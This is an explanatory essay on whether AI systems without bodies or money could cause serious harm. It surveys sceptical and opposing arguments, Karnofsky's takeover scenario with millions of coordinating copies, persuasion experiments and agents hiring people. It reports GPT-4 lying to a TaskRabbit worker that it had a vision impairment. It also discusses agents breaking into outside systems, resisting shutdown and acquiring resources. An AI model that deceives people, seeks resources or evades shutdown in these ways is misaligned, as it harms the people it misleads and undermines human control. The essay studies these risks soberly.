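# Whether AI systems without hands or resources can cause serious harm on their own, and why people disagree

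## What the disagreement is about

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems such as ChatGPT are computer programs that run in data centres, take in text or images, and produce text, images or computer code. They have no bodies, own no property and hold no office. Since 2023 some prominent researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, have warned that more capable systems of this kind could do enormous damage, perhaps even destroy humanity. Other people find this hard to believe because a program without hands or money seems able to hurt someone only if a person uses it to do so.

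*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) observes that critics of warnings about existential risk from AI have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts, and rarely in scholarly work. As a result, the argument that AI systems without hands or money can't cause serious harm on their own tends to appear in fragments, with some premises unstated.

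### The sceptical argument and its counterpart

A common argument is that computers cannot hurt us because they have no arms or legs. *Stuxnet, not Skynet*, a forum post that disputes this argument, says newcomers to the debate fix on it. *No, AI Does Not Pose an Existential Risk to Humanity* (2023), a post on the blog Economics from the Top Down, argues that minds need bodies and that an AI system's only body is one that humans maintain, so at worst "a bot goes rogue and we pull its plug". In Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that even an artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" without human cooperation. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines a superintelligent program that designs a faster chip in an instant but still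 needs fabrication plants, imported materials and a great deal of energy to manufacture it.

In this argument, *means* refers to anything a system can use to affect the world, including hands, money, computers, passwords, and people who act for it.

1. Serious harm needs physical action or control of resources.
2. An AI system has neither unless humans supply them.
3. Humans can withhold these means, or withdraw them.
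4. Therefore an AI system cannot cause serious harm on its own.

This version is stronger than the one about arms and legs because it allows that money can substitute for physical strength, and that AI systems act on the world every day through equipment people have given them. It depends mostly on premise 3. The most careful current defence of that premise comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also argue that people can keep AI systems under control without first solving alignment, the problem of giving a system goals that match human ones. They write that the limits "are (and should be)" external, which makes premise 3 partly a description of the world and partly advice.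 The premise holds only as far as people follow that advice.

The opposing argument accepts premise 1 and parts company after it.

1. Serious harm needs physical action or control of resources.
2. A sufficiently capable AI system that can reach people or the internet can obtain both without anyone choosing to supply them for that purpose. It can hire, persuade or deceive people, operate machines remotely, or break into accounts and computers.
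3. Humans can withhold or withdraw means only if they notice the problem in time and can reach everything the system has acquired. A sufficiently capable system could prevent either.
4. Therefore such a system could cause serious harm although no human intended it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to be lethal, defend this second premise in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a system could pay, blackmail or trick people into helping, or simply ask them. With direct use of the internet, they argue, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer, and it could take over robots if it needed a body. For the third premise, IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* draws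 an analogy with AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. On this view, saying we can "just switch off" a superintelligent system is like saying we can beat AlphaGo by just putting stones on the right squares. A winning move may exist, but a person has to find it against a better player. A sceptic can fairly answer that AlphaGo is given its stones at the start of each game, while the dispute is about whether an AI system would have any resources to use.

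Both arguments have gaps. Humans may be able to withdraw a system's means and still not do so, so the sceptic needs a demanding version of premise 3, in which the right people notice in time and have both the power and the motive to act. The opposing argument applies to "sufficiently capable" systems but does not specify how capable that is, or whether any existing system comes near it.

The word "supply" is also ambiguous, so two people can argue about premise 2 of the sceptical argument without noticing that they read it differently. Suppose a system deceives a bank clerk into making a transfer. If the clerk counts as a human who supplied the money, premise 2 is true almost by definition, since people own or run nearly everything. But the clerk doesn't know there is anything to withhold, so the sceptic then has to defend premise 3. If people only count as supplying something when they do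 it knowingly, premise 2 is a substantive claim about the world, and one good case of a system getting what it needed by deceit would refute it.

"On its own" also needs a careful definition. Here it describes harm that no human intended, as opposed to *misuse*, in which someone uses an AI system to cause harm deliberately. The term can't exclude all human contribution, because people build the data centres and pay for the electricity. Swoboda and colleagues group accidents with misuse, and separate both from systems that pursue goals against human interests. That grouping suits a survey of extinction scenarios, but this dispute is about what a system can do without a human culprit, so it should include accidental harm by an agent carrying out a legitimate task.

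### What an AI agent is

Premise 2 was easier to accept when AI systems only answered questions. Much of the dispute is now about *AI agents*, which are models that run in a loop with tools, so they can take an action, see the result and choose the next step.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon on Friday for under 200 euros. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what text should come next. The model outputs only text, so it writes a request in an agreed format, in effect "search for flights to Lisbon, Friday". Ordinary software reads the request, runs the matching tool, here a program that queries an airline's website, and returns the list of flights to the model. The model compares prices and writes its next request. If the cheapest flight has sold out, the software reports this as text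 too, and the model picks another. This repeats until the agent has booked a ticket or stops trying.

An agent can search for flights without any special standing, but to buy a ticket it needs *credentials*, which prove to another computer that a request comes from someone entitled to make it. These might be the traveller's airline password, a card number, or a key, which is a long string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. An airline's computer accepts a valid credential from whoever presents it. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a security researcher's warning that an attacker who gets hold of an agent's configuration file, with all the credentials in it, can impersonate the agent's owner.

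*Permissions* are the rules about what the agent may do with its tools and credentials. The traveller might let it read her calendar but not change it, cap its spending at 200 euros, and require it to ask before it pays. How reliable such a rule is depends on what enforces it. If the bank enforces the cap, the agent cannot exceed it with that card, whatever text the model produces. A cap written only in the agent's instructions works as long as the model complies.

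Both sides can use this errand to support their argument. The traveller handed over the card and can cancel it, which illustrates premises 2 and 3 of the sceptical argument. Yet an agent with free access to her computer might also find her employer's card details in an old email, though nobody gave it those details for this purpose. In Live Science's *Autonomy always begins with something a human hands it* (2026), Loris Degioanni, the founder of a cybersecurity company, gives each side some support when he says that "people set the goals and provision the means", but that agents decide how to reach those goals.

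*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) classes systems like the booking agent as digital agents, because they perceive and act entirely within computers. It puts embodied agents, such as robots and driverless cars, at the other extreme. It also describes an intermediate kind, such as smart glasses that monitor a task through a camera and give the wearer instructions for the next step. The glasses have no hands, but their instructions still lead to physical acts because the wearer carries them out.

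### Harm, footholds, autonomy and intent

*Serious harm* here means many deaths or damage on a national scale, such as a winter blackout that lasts for weeks and kills thousands of people. It does not include harm to one person, such as a wrong ticket or an emptied bank account. Human extinction and permanent loss of human control over events are larger still and need their own names, because people confuse harms of different sizes. Swoboda and colleagues found that both those who give the warnings and those who reject them use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. Economics from the Top Down puts the existential risk from an AI without a self-sustaining body at "precisely zero", but even if that is right, it does not settle whether such a system could kill fifty thousand people.

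A *foothold* is unauthorised access, money or influence that an AI system has gained without yet causing serious harm. An agent that has stolen a working password to a hospital's appointment system, but has changed nothing there, has a foothold. Without a separate term, some people would count the stolen password as a near-catastrophe, while others would dismiss it because no patient was harmed.

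*Autonomy* is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out steps without a human approving each one. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade it by the role that remains for the user. Applied to the flight, their five levels look like this:

| The traveller's role | How the booking goes |
|---|---|
| Operator | She plans and books; the agent helps when she asks |
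| Collaborator | They divide the work, and she can take over at any point |
| Consultant | The agent plans and searches, and asks for her preferences on the way |
| Approver | The agent turns to her only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve |
| Observer | The agent makes every decision and she watches |

Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each action. In judging harm, though, what an agent does matters more than how it was designed. If its developers meant it to ask before paying and it pays without asking, it has acted autonomously. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from the range of things an agent can do. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day with nobody watching, so it has high autonomy but can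 do very little. High autonomy alone therefore does not answer the sceptic, who can reply that such an agent still lacks the means to cause serious harm.

Full autonomy may not be the right threshold either. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, notes, citing 2025 work, that classifications include fully autonomous agents although none is yet in operation. Their absence would settle the dispute only if serious harm required full autonomy.

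People use the word "intent" for two different things without distinguishing them. *Functional intent* is behaviour that is organised around a goal and adapts when something blocks it, whether or not anything is felt. If the airline's site rejects the card and the agent tries a second site, then a travel agency's chat window, its behaviour shows functional intent. A script that presses the same dead button forty times shows little or none. Functional intent is a matter of degree and doesn't require much of a mind. Chai and Railton give the example of a sponge larva, which has only a precursor to a nervous system and cannot plan, yet swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle.

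*Mental intent* is consciously wanting an outcome. The traveller wants to be in Lisbon because her sister is getting married there, and she will be miserable if she misses it. The agent can search for a seat without wanting anything in this way. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing agents have conscious experience, but they grant that very little is understood about what experience is or what it contributes. Feng and colleagues avoid the question by using "intention" for any impetus to action, and they acknowledge that some people deny artificial agents can form a true intention.

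### Can it, would it, and would it without being told?

The numbered arguments are about ability, but many people doubt the danger because they think a machine has no reason to attack anybody. Pinker addresses ability and motive separately in his Popular Science piece. He argues that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and that a designed system need not inherit the drive to dominate that evolution gave to humans. He uses the brain in the vat to respond to the case of a system that did try to attack. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, also treats goal-directedness as a separate step when she lays out the standard case for the risk, before looking for weaknesses in it.

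The disagreement is easier to understand as three questions, taken in order. The first is whether a system could cause serious harm with means it has or could get. The second is whether it would carry out the harm in circumstances likely to arise, including when someone who wants the harm done asks for it. The third is whether it would do so in those circumstances without being asked.

An engineer might believe, without contradiction, that an agent with a grid operator's passwords could black out a country but wouldn't, whether or not someone asked it to. She might think that developers train their models to refuse such requests, that the training works, and that nothing in it would lead a model to start a blackout unasked. A colleague with less faith in the refusals might worry about misuse, because he thinks the agent would cause a blackout if told to, but not otherwise.

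People who accept every step of the argument often appeal to *instrumental goals*, which are worth pursuing because they help with many other goals. Examples include gaining resources and staying switched on. They reason that a system could cause harm without anyone asking for it, because almost any large task would give it some use for more resources and some reason to resist shutdown. Whether a system would seek resources or dominance is a separate question from whether it could gain them (premise 2), so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

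People can also mean different things by "told". The traveller told the agent to book a flight, but she did not tell it to use her employer's card. If it uses the card, it has followed an instruction and also done something nobody instructed. The same is true of several of the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into outside systems. A person might say the agent acted "without being told" if they are thinking of the theft, but not if they are thinking of the booking.

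A sensible order for judging the dispute starts with the comparisons, since a prisoner who runs a gang from his cell and a brain in a vat suggest opposite answers before any facts are considered. Hands come next, then money, computers and access, because these decide premise 2. The remaining gap between a foothold and serious harm follows, since if premise 3 holds anywhere, it holds there. Autonomy comes after that, because the question of how much of the work a system did by itself makes sense only once it is clear what the work involves. Intent comes last because it is the hardest to establish and serious harm may not require it.

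## Comparing an AI system with people who lack hands or money

Nobody has seen an AI system try to overpower a country, so both sides reason from cases they know better. In a *reduced-capability comparison*, they consider how much a person, an animal or an organisation without hands or money can do, and apply the answer to AI. Sceptics choose cases in which someone clever achieves nothing, and their opponents choose cases in which someone who can only talk does a great deal of damage. Both kinds are easy to find, so a comparison proves little until someone has checked that the case resembles AI in the relevant respect.

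### The cat that will not enter its carrier

The best-known sceptical case is Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk the software developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had described a machine that becomes far more intelligent than people. In Cegłowski's summary, the machine then persuades people to give it factories, custom DNA or an internet connection.

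Cegłowski asks how the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move and spoke through a computer, would get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to persuade it, but if it still didn't want to go in, he could do nothing. Cegłowski expects the objection that Hawking was disabled, and he replies that an AI system would also start without a body, on a server, and would "have to talk to people to get what it wants". He adds that if the gap in intelligence is big enough, the system may be no better at thinking like a human than we are at thinking like a cat.

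Cegłowski also argues that even an AI system with a body might struggle to make people do what it wants. Albert Einstein had working arms, but he would have had to use force on a reluctant cat, and the cat could have resisted fairly well. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers hunted emus with machine guns mounted on trucks, but the birds scattered and outlasted them.

### People who act at a distance

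The other side points to people who act through others or through a computer. Presidents order air strikes without flying the planes. Gang leaders have ordered killings from prison, with no weapon and little more than a smuggled phone or a visitor to carry the message. Millions of people do skilled work through a computer for employers they have never met.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey that sets out sceptical arguments in order to rebut them, quotes a stronger claim from a 2017 Vanity Fair article, that an agent with full control of the internet could affect the world far more than one with full control of a sophisticated robot. The survey also disputes an argument by two academics, Johnson and Verdicchio, that a machine can act only if its software contains a command connected to "embodied actuators" (motors and other moving parts), and that anything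 beyond this would be magic. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that an online system could hire people and use digital currencies, internet-connected devices and DNA synthesis.

The most detailed comparison is in Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes in 2022. He asks whether an attack by AI systems could succeed, leaving aside why they would attack. The system he imagines has no body and need not be superhumanly intelligent, but it can do anything a human could do working remotely from a computer. It could therefore recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment from a distance, and make money from research and trading. He compares such systems to a huge and rapidly growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet who are trying to take down our civilisation using only the internet. He argues that we should worry about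 those humans, and therefore about an equally large number of AI systems without bodies.

The size of that population matters to Karnofsky's argument. He bases his estimate on AI systems needing much more computing power to train than to run. Adapting figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while running one copy takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second. Dividing the two gives 10¹⁶ seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could therefore reuse the same computing power to run some 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the US armed forces with their reserves, and between 5 and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware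 and run more copies.

Karnofsky assumes that such a system arrives around 2036 and says a later date would only make the numbers larger. He also warns that he is simplifying. Cotra's report sets bounds on what might be needed, and doesn't predict that one system will emerge from one enormous training run.

### Three lists

Any of these comparisons is easier to judge with three lists written out.

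1. What the two cases share, such as speech and the ability to plan.
2. What the human has and the AI system lacks, such as legal standing, a reputation, allies, and the trust of people who know them.
3. What the AI system has and the human lacks, such as the ability to run as many copies, greater speed, and no need of sleep.

The next step is to find which difference the conclusion depends on. A practical way is to change one entry at a time in the familiar case and see whether the outcome changes. If it doesn't, that entry can be ignored, however striking it looks. As a rough guide, the second list matters most when arguing from a powerful human to a powerful AI system, because the human's power may come from something the system doesn't have. The third list matters more when arguing from a helpless human to a helpless AI system.

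For Hawking and his cat, the lists look like this:

| Both | Only Hawking | Only the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Great intelligence | Legal standing, so that he can own things and sign contracts | Many copies at once |
| No way to use force | Fame, and the trust of people who know him | Greater speed |
| Words that come out of a machine | Family, colleagues and paid assistants | No need of sleep |

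The entries in the last column make no difference to the cat, since even a thousand Hawkings couldn't reason it into the carrier. The middle column does make a difference, because if Hawking may call on an assistant, he can ask her to put the cat in the carrier, and she will. The real Hawking got many things done this way. Cegłowski's conclusion holds only if Hawking has no helpers.

The lists also leave out a difference between the targets. A cat doesn't understand sentences, so nobody can offer it wages, send it a forged letter or lie to it on the phone, but all of these can work on people. When Cegłowski says that an AI system would have to talk to people, he is describing a target that, unlike the cat, can be influenced by talk.

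His fallback argument is that a very intelligent system might not be able to think like a human. That may be true of some possible machine, but it is an odd worry about language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Influencing someone also doesn't require thinking like them. A cat owner can predict how her cat will react when she opens a tin of tuna without knowing what it is like to be a cat.

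Hawking also has to move one particular cat, whereas an AI system that wants a parcel collected can ask thousands of people and needs only one to agree. Its copies and speed do help here. Experiments on persuading and hiring people can measure how often they agree, which the cat example has no bearing on.

The example of Hawking's cat does support the narrower claim that intelligence alone may achieve nothing against a target that won't cooperate. That is a fair answer to some people on the other side, who write as if being clever were enough. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, for example, list the channels open to a system that is online, then add that a superintelligence could manage with even less because "it is simply smarter" and we can't predict how it would outsmart us. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the possibility of extinction seriously, but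 they also reject the idea that more capable AI is automatically more dangerous. For a system acting by itself, they think the danger depends on factors such as what it has access to, how long it can persist and how weak the safeguards are. But we can't conclude anything from the cat about an agent with helpers, whether the helpers are loyal, hired or deceived.

Cegłowski's examples of Einstein's cat and the emus are weaker evidence than he thinks. People regularly take unwilling cats to the vet, and the emus survived by scattering across open country, which a hospital or a power station cannot do. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* gives a counterexample, estimating that humans have caused the loss of 80% of chimpanzees in about a century through habitat destruction, poaching and disease, although killing chimpanzees is illegal. The same post uses the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs to argue that a few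 sizeable advantages and ordinary methods can bring down a state. But in all of these cases the better-equipped side had hands, and usually guns as well, so they don't show what an agent could do without them. One commenter on the post raises roughly this objection, saying that every route to human extinction it describes requires robot factories, killer drones or virus laboratories, and that the AI system can't complete the final step if humans keep control of those.

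### The prisoner's followers

A prisoner who runs a gang from his cell has a lot in common with an AI system. Both are confined and can act only through messages, so they need other people to do anything physical, and the people overseeing them can in principle read what they send. Among other advantages, the AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once, while the prisoner has to wait to use a phone.

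People carry out the imprisoned gang leader's orders because he built a following before his arrest. His followers expect a reward if they obey, or fear what other members will do if they refuse. A stranger in the same cell, just as cunning and with the same phone, but in a country where he knew nobody, would have to ring numbers at random to arrange a murder. He might eventually manage it with a lie or a promise of money, but the gang leader's success is no evidence that he would.

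The prisoner's case shows that someone with loyal followers can have people killed without leaving his cell, but not how an agent with no followers would get any. A handful of murders also falls well short of many deaths or damage to a whole country.

Still, an AI system that people don't trust might persuade them by impersonating someone they do trust. The stranger in the cell would do much better if he could imitate the gang leader's voice or write from his account. Anyone who argues from the prisoner to AI therefore needs evidence that such impersonation works, including on followers who check whether a message is real.

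Leaders who act through orders can cause harm on the relevant scale, since one order can start a war, but this power comes from their office. If a president's term ends at noon, an order that would have sent bombers at 11.59 has no effect at 12.01, although the person giving it is just as clever and persuasive as before. An AI system holds no office, and although it might advise or impersonate someone who does, each of those is a separate claim about how people and institutions would respond. The example of leaders does refute the crude objection that AI systems lack arms and legs, but the stronger sceptical argument allows for control of resources and does not depend on that objection.

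### Remote workers and another planet

Whether an AI system is comparable to a remote worker depends on the task. The comparison holds for writing software for a company the system has never visited, once the company has provided a login, because a human programmer doesn't use her passport or bank account to write the code. But she relies heavily on both to find work with strangers, collect the pay and rent an office, so for those tasks the comparison fails unless the system can find substitutes. Legal standing also restrains the human, since an employer can sue a dishonest programmer or call the police. It isn't obvious what the equivalent threat to a program would be.

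The claim about the internet and the robot has a different weakness. It compares two kinds of means but assumes that the agent already has full control of one of them, the internet, which no person, company or government has. The quotation then shifts from an agent with full control to one that "could use the Internet really well". Many people use the internet really well without access to every bank's accounts and every hospital's records, which full control would include. The claim is plausible for an agent with full control, but the two sides disagree about whether a system could get from using the internet well to having anything like control of it.

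Karnofsky's comparison is harder to fault because he states most of his assumptions. One remote worker is no threat to civilisation, so his conclusion depends on the number of copies, which comes from the third list, and on their coordination. If 300 million copies each work on a separate assignment, they may cause accidents, but they are not attacking anyone. *Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined*, a reply by someone who is not a sceptic about AI risk, focuses on this assumption. Bribing people, deploying military robots and protecting servers from shutdown all seem to need something like a central planner with a detailed and constantly updated picture of the world. The reply asks what kinds of awareness and planning it would take to match, for example, the US military's picture, and what alarms a system would set off while developing them.

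Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems would coordinate, and suggests in a footnote that they could open email accounts and write to each other. Being able to communicate doesn't show that they would agree on a plan or keep to it. Copies of one system might agree more easily than 300 million strangers would, because they had the same training, but they would probably also share the same blind spots.

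Whether rival AI systems would protect us also depends on this assumption. Sceptics often reply that if many companies and governments have AI, no single system can overpower the rest. Karnofsky agrees that this answers many frightening stories about AI, but he thinks it fails if the systems have different goals from humans and are willing to work together against us. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a forum post that tries to turn his essay into a concrete story, tentatively concludes that his scenario of hundreds of millions of AIs leaves out the likely geopolitics and messiness of the period.

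Living on another planet also gives the attackers an advantage unrelated to their numbers or skill, because they have their own power stations that nobody on Earth can switch off. Karnofsky's 300 million copies would begin on computers owned by the company that trained them, using electricity the company pays for. If the hostile population lived in a warehouse in Iowa and depended on us for air, we would still have reason to worry, but we would first ask whether anyone would notice in time to act.

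Karnofsky anticipates this objection. He grants that the possibility of shutdown would make things harder for the AI systems, but he thinks a large population of them would probably find some way to protect itself. He supports this with scenarios he calls "necessarily speculative". In one, human allies rent servers and buy property for the systems, so that everything officially belongs to a person and the authorities have trouble spotting the danger. Like the prisoner, those systems would need willing helpers on the outside.

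## Getting people and machines to do physical work

An AI system that needs something carried, mixed or switched on could persuade someone to do it, pay someone, instruct a person who already wants it done, or operate a machine. Researchers have studied persuasion in large experiments and instruction in one careful trial. The evidence on hiring comes mostly from one unusual marketplace and a couple of experimental businesses, and the argument about robots is largely a forecast.

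### Persuading people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI model or a person who tried to raise that figure, and then rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Some participants had a neutral chat instead, and the researchers measured a persuader's effect as the shift in agreement beyond that group's.

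| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, four of them world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers then let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI still led by 4.1 points.

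AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produces. The models wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much people's views shifted, and false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing false claims. If this holds outside the experiment, a system that persuades people this way gains little from being honest.

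The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

This doesn't show that AI could talk people into something dangerous. The participants were giving part of a small bonus to a well-known charity, and saying yes carried no risk. Someone who agrees to a dangerous act may lose a job or go to prison, and has good reason to ask somebody else first. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and note that people who wouldn't volunteer for such conversations may respond differently. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve a direct test of a dangerous request,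 so the evidence will probably stay indirect.

Persuading people is different from getting them to obey. People in these experiments changed an answer or gave a few pence, whereas a gang leader's followers keep carrying out orders that require sacrifice. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. People from the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their conversation, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of having talked to either the AI or a canvasser.

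The difference matters for any plan with several steps. If a helper has an 80% chance of agreeing to each of ten requests, and each decision is independent, he has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of agreeing to all ten. Real decisions aren't independent, since someone who has agreed twice may feel committed or become suspicious.

A system could make up for a low rate of agreement by asking more people, but not always safely. Suppose one person in 10,000 would help with something plainly criminal. A system that asked a million people would find a hundred helpers, but it would also reveal its plan to 999,900 others, any of whom could call the police. A request that seems innocent avoids this risk because it doesn't reveal the plan. The most likely helpers are therefore people who don't know what they are helping with, like the deceived bank clerk.

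A long relationship with an AI system may influence people more than a single chat. On their website, If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares point to what happened when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users. Many users demanded it back, which surprised some OpenAI researchers, although the model had not been trying to recruit supporters. These users wanted the product for themselves and complaining took little effort, so this wasn't obedience to the model. But experiments with single short conversations can't show what months of daily use would do, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave repeated conversations to future work. Their experiments also don't test the effects of pressure, such as an agent's use of false identities to press a software maintainer.

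People sometimes turn up when an AI system invites them. Yudkowsky and Soares mention language models that planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it, and another that caused hundreds to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist. OpenClaw Manchester (2026) advertised a hotel meetup on 1 April as organised "entirely" by Gaskell, an agent running on software called OpenClaw. The advertisement may overstate Gaskell's role, since hotels normally want a person or company to take responsibility for a booking. People expected to enjoy all of these events. The parade is the most striking case because false information was enough to bring a crowd to one place, with no plan behind it.

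### Paying people

The best-known case of an AI system hiring someone comes from OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model. In a test, GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. People often retell the case as if the model had thought of everything itself.

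ARC Evals, which ran the test, later published much of the transcript in *The TaskRabbit example*, which shows how much help the model had. The researchers told the model in its prompt that it could not solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name, an email address and a debit card with $250 on it. The model could not use a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described each page in text. When another CAPTCHA blocked the login, the model proposed passing it to a copy of itself. A researcher replaced that idea with a hint that the hired worker could solve the CAPTCHA.

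The model handled the rest: it wrote the advertisement, offered $20, picked a worker and chatted with them. Nobody told it to lie about its eyesight. Just before it did, it wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal it was a robot. By the time it gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip, the CAPTCHA had expired, and the researcher ended the test without the model getting in.

The episode is good evidence that a model from early 2023 could deceive a paid worker during a small errand. It provides little evidence about whether the model would have thought of hiring anyone, or could have paid without the researchers' card. OpenAI also reported that preliminary tests had found GPT-4 "ineffective" at copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown in the outside world.

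RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people directly, opened in February 2026. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* describes it as probably a gimmick. The early jobs included holding a sign that said an AI had paid for it ($100) and collecting a registered package from a post office. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing in that time. RentAHuman claims more than 787,000 profiles on its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, so there seems to be no shortage of people willing to sign up.

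It is much harder to tell how many of the employers are AI systems. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 listings from the site on 20 February and found that 99 came through channels meant for software. One account posted 20 jobs, typically 28 seconds apart. That timing points to automation, but a person can use a script to post jobs. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined a larger set from 31 May that contained 779 genuine tasks. Only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the employer, and those came from 20 display names. Three-quarters of the 72 involved physical action, compared with 45% of listings with a human label.

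YeckehZaare warns that the labels come from users or the platforms and do not prove that an AI system acted independently. A listing labelled as human can also come from an AI system. In the February data, the site labelled 300 of the 303 listings as human, including every one that arrived through a software channel.

There is little evidence that these listings led to much work. Mehta and Deshkumar give inconsistent totals for filled places, but their breakdown by channel puts the share filled at around 1%. In the May data, more than half of the tasks had already been cancelled, and YeckehZaare did not observe whether anyone completed the others. Two rival sites were nearly empty, and in August one still had no open listings and the other had four.

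This failure gives sceptics only limited support, however. A system with a working payment card and an email address can order from ordinary couriers and tradespeople, who rarely ask why a customer wants a parcel moved. Some workers also apply for dubious jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that appeared to seek help with fraud, one of which drew 87 applications. Those applications don't show that anyone went on to commit a crime, and people rather than AI systems may have written the listings.

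Better evidence comes from businesses that the company Andon Labs has set up for AI agents to run. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent named Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, but it also made scheduling mistakes and placed large orders the shop didn't need. Fortune (2026) describes a café where the lead agent posted job listings, read CVs, interviewed people by phone and made the offers itself. So an AI system can already recruit people to do physical work and manage them day to day.

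But people supplied Luna with the money and the lease, and Fortune reports that the shop's two full-time workers are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and legal protection. The company provides the legal standing that Luna lacks. An agent that had escaped its owner's control would have to do without such an employer or deceive someone into acting as one. It could arrange one-off errands more easily than permanent staff, because a courier needs only a payment and an address, not the contract and payroll that an employee requires. It would still have to earn or steal the money for those errands.

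Work done by paid strangers is also hard to check. An employer who can't visit the site has to trust the worker or ask for proof, and 57% of the listings with an agent or bot label asked for photographs, compared with 35% of those with a human label. A photograph can show that someone held up a sign, but it is poor proof that someone carried out a delicate procedure correctly, which limits how useful hired strangers are for skilled work.

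### Instructing willing people

Some people already want a piece of physical work done and lack only the knowledge. An AI system only has to give them instructions good enough for them to succeed, because they don't need persuading.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use AI models. These were the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but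 no lessons in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which materials to request.

On the study's main measure, completing the three central tasks, 4 of 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). With only nine successes in total, that difference means very little. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore range from a moderate hindrance to a considerable help, but a fivefold improvement looks unlikely.

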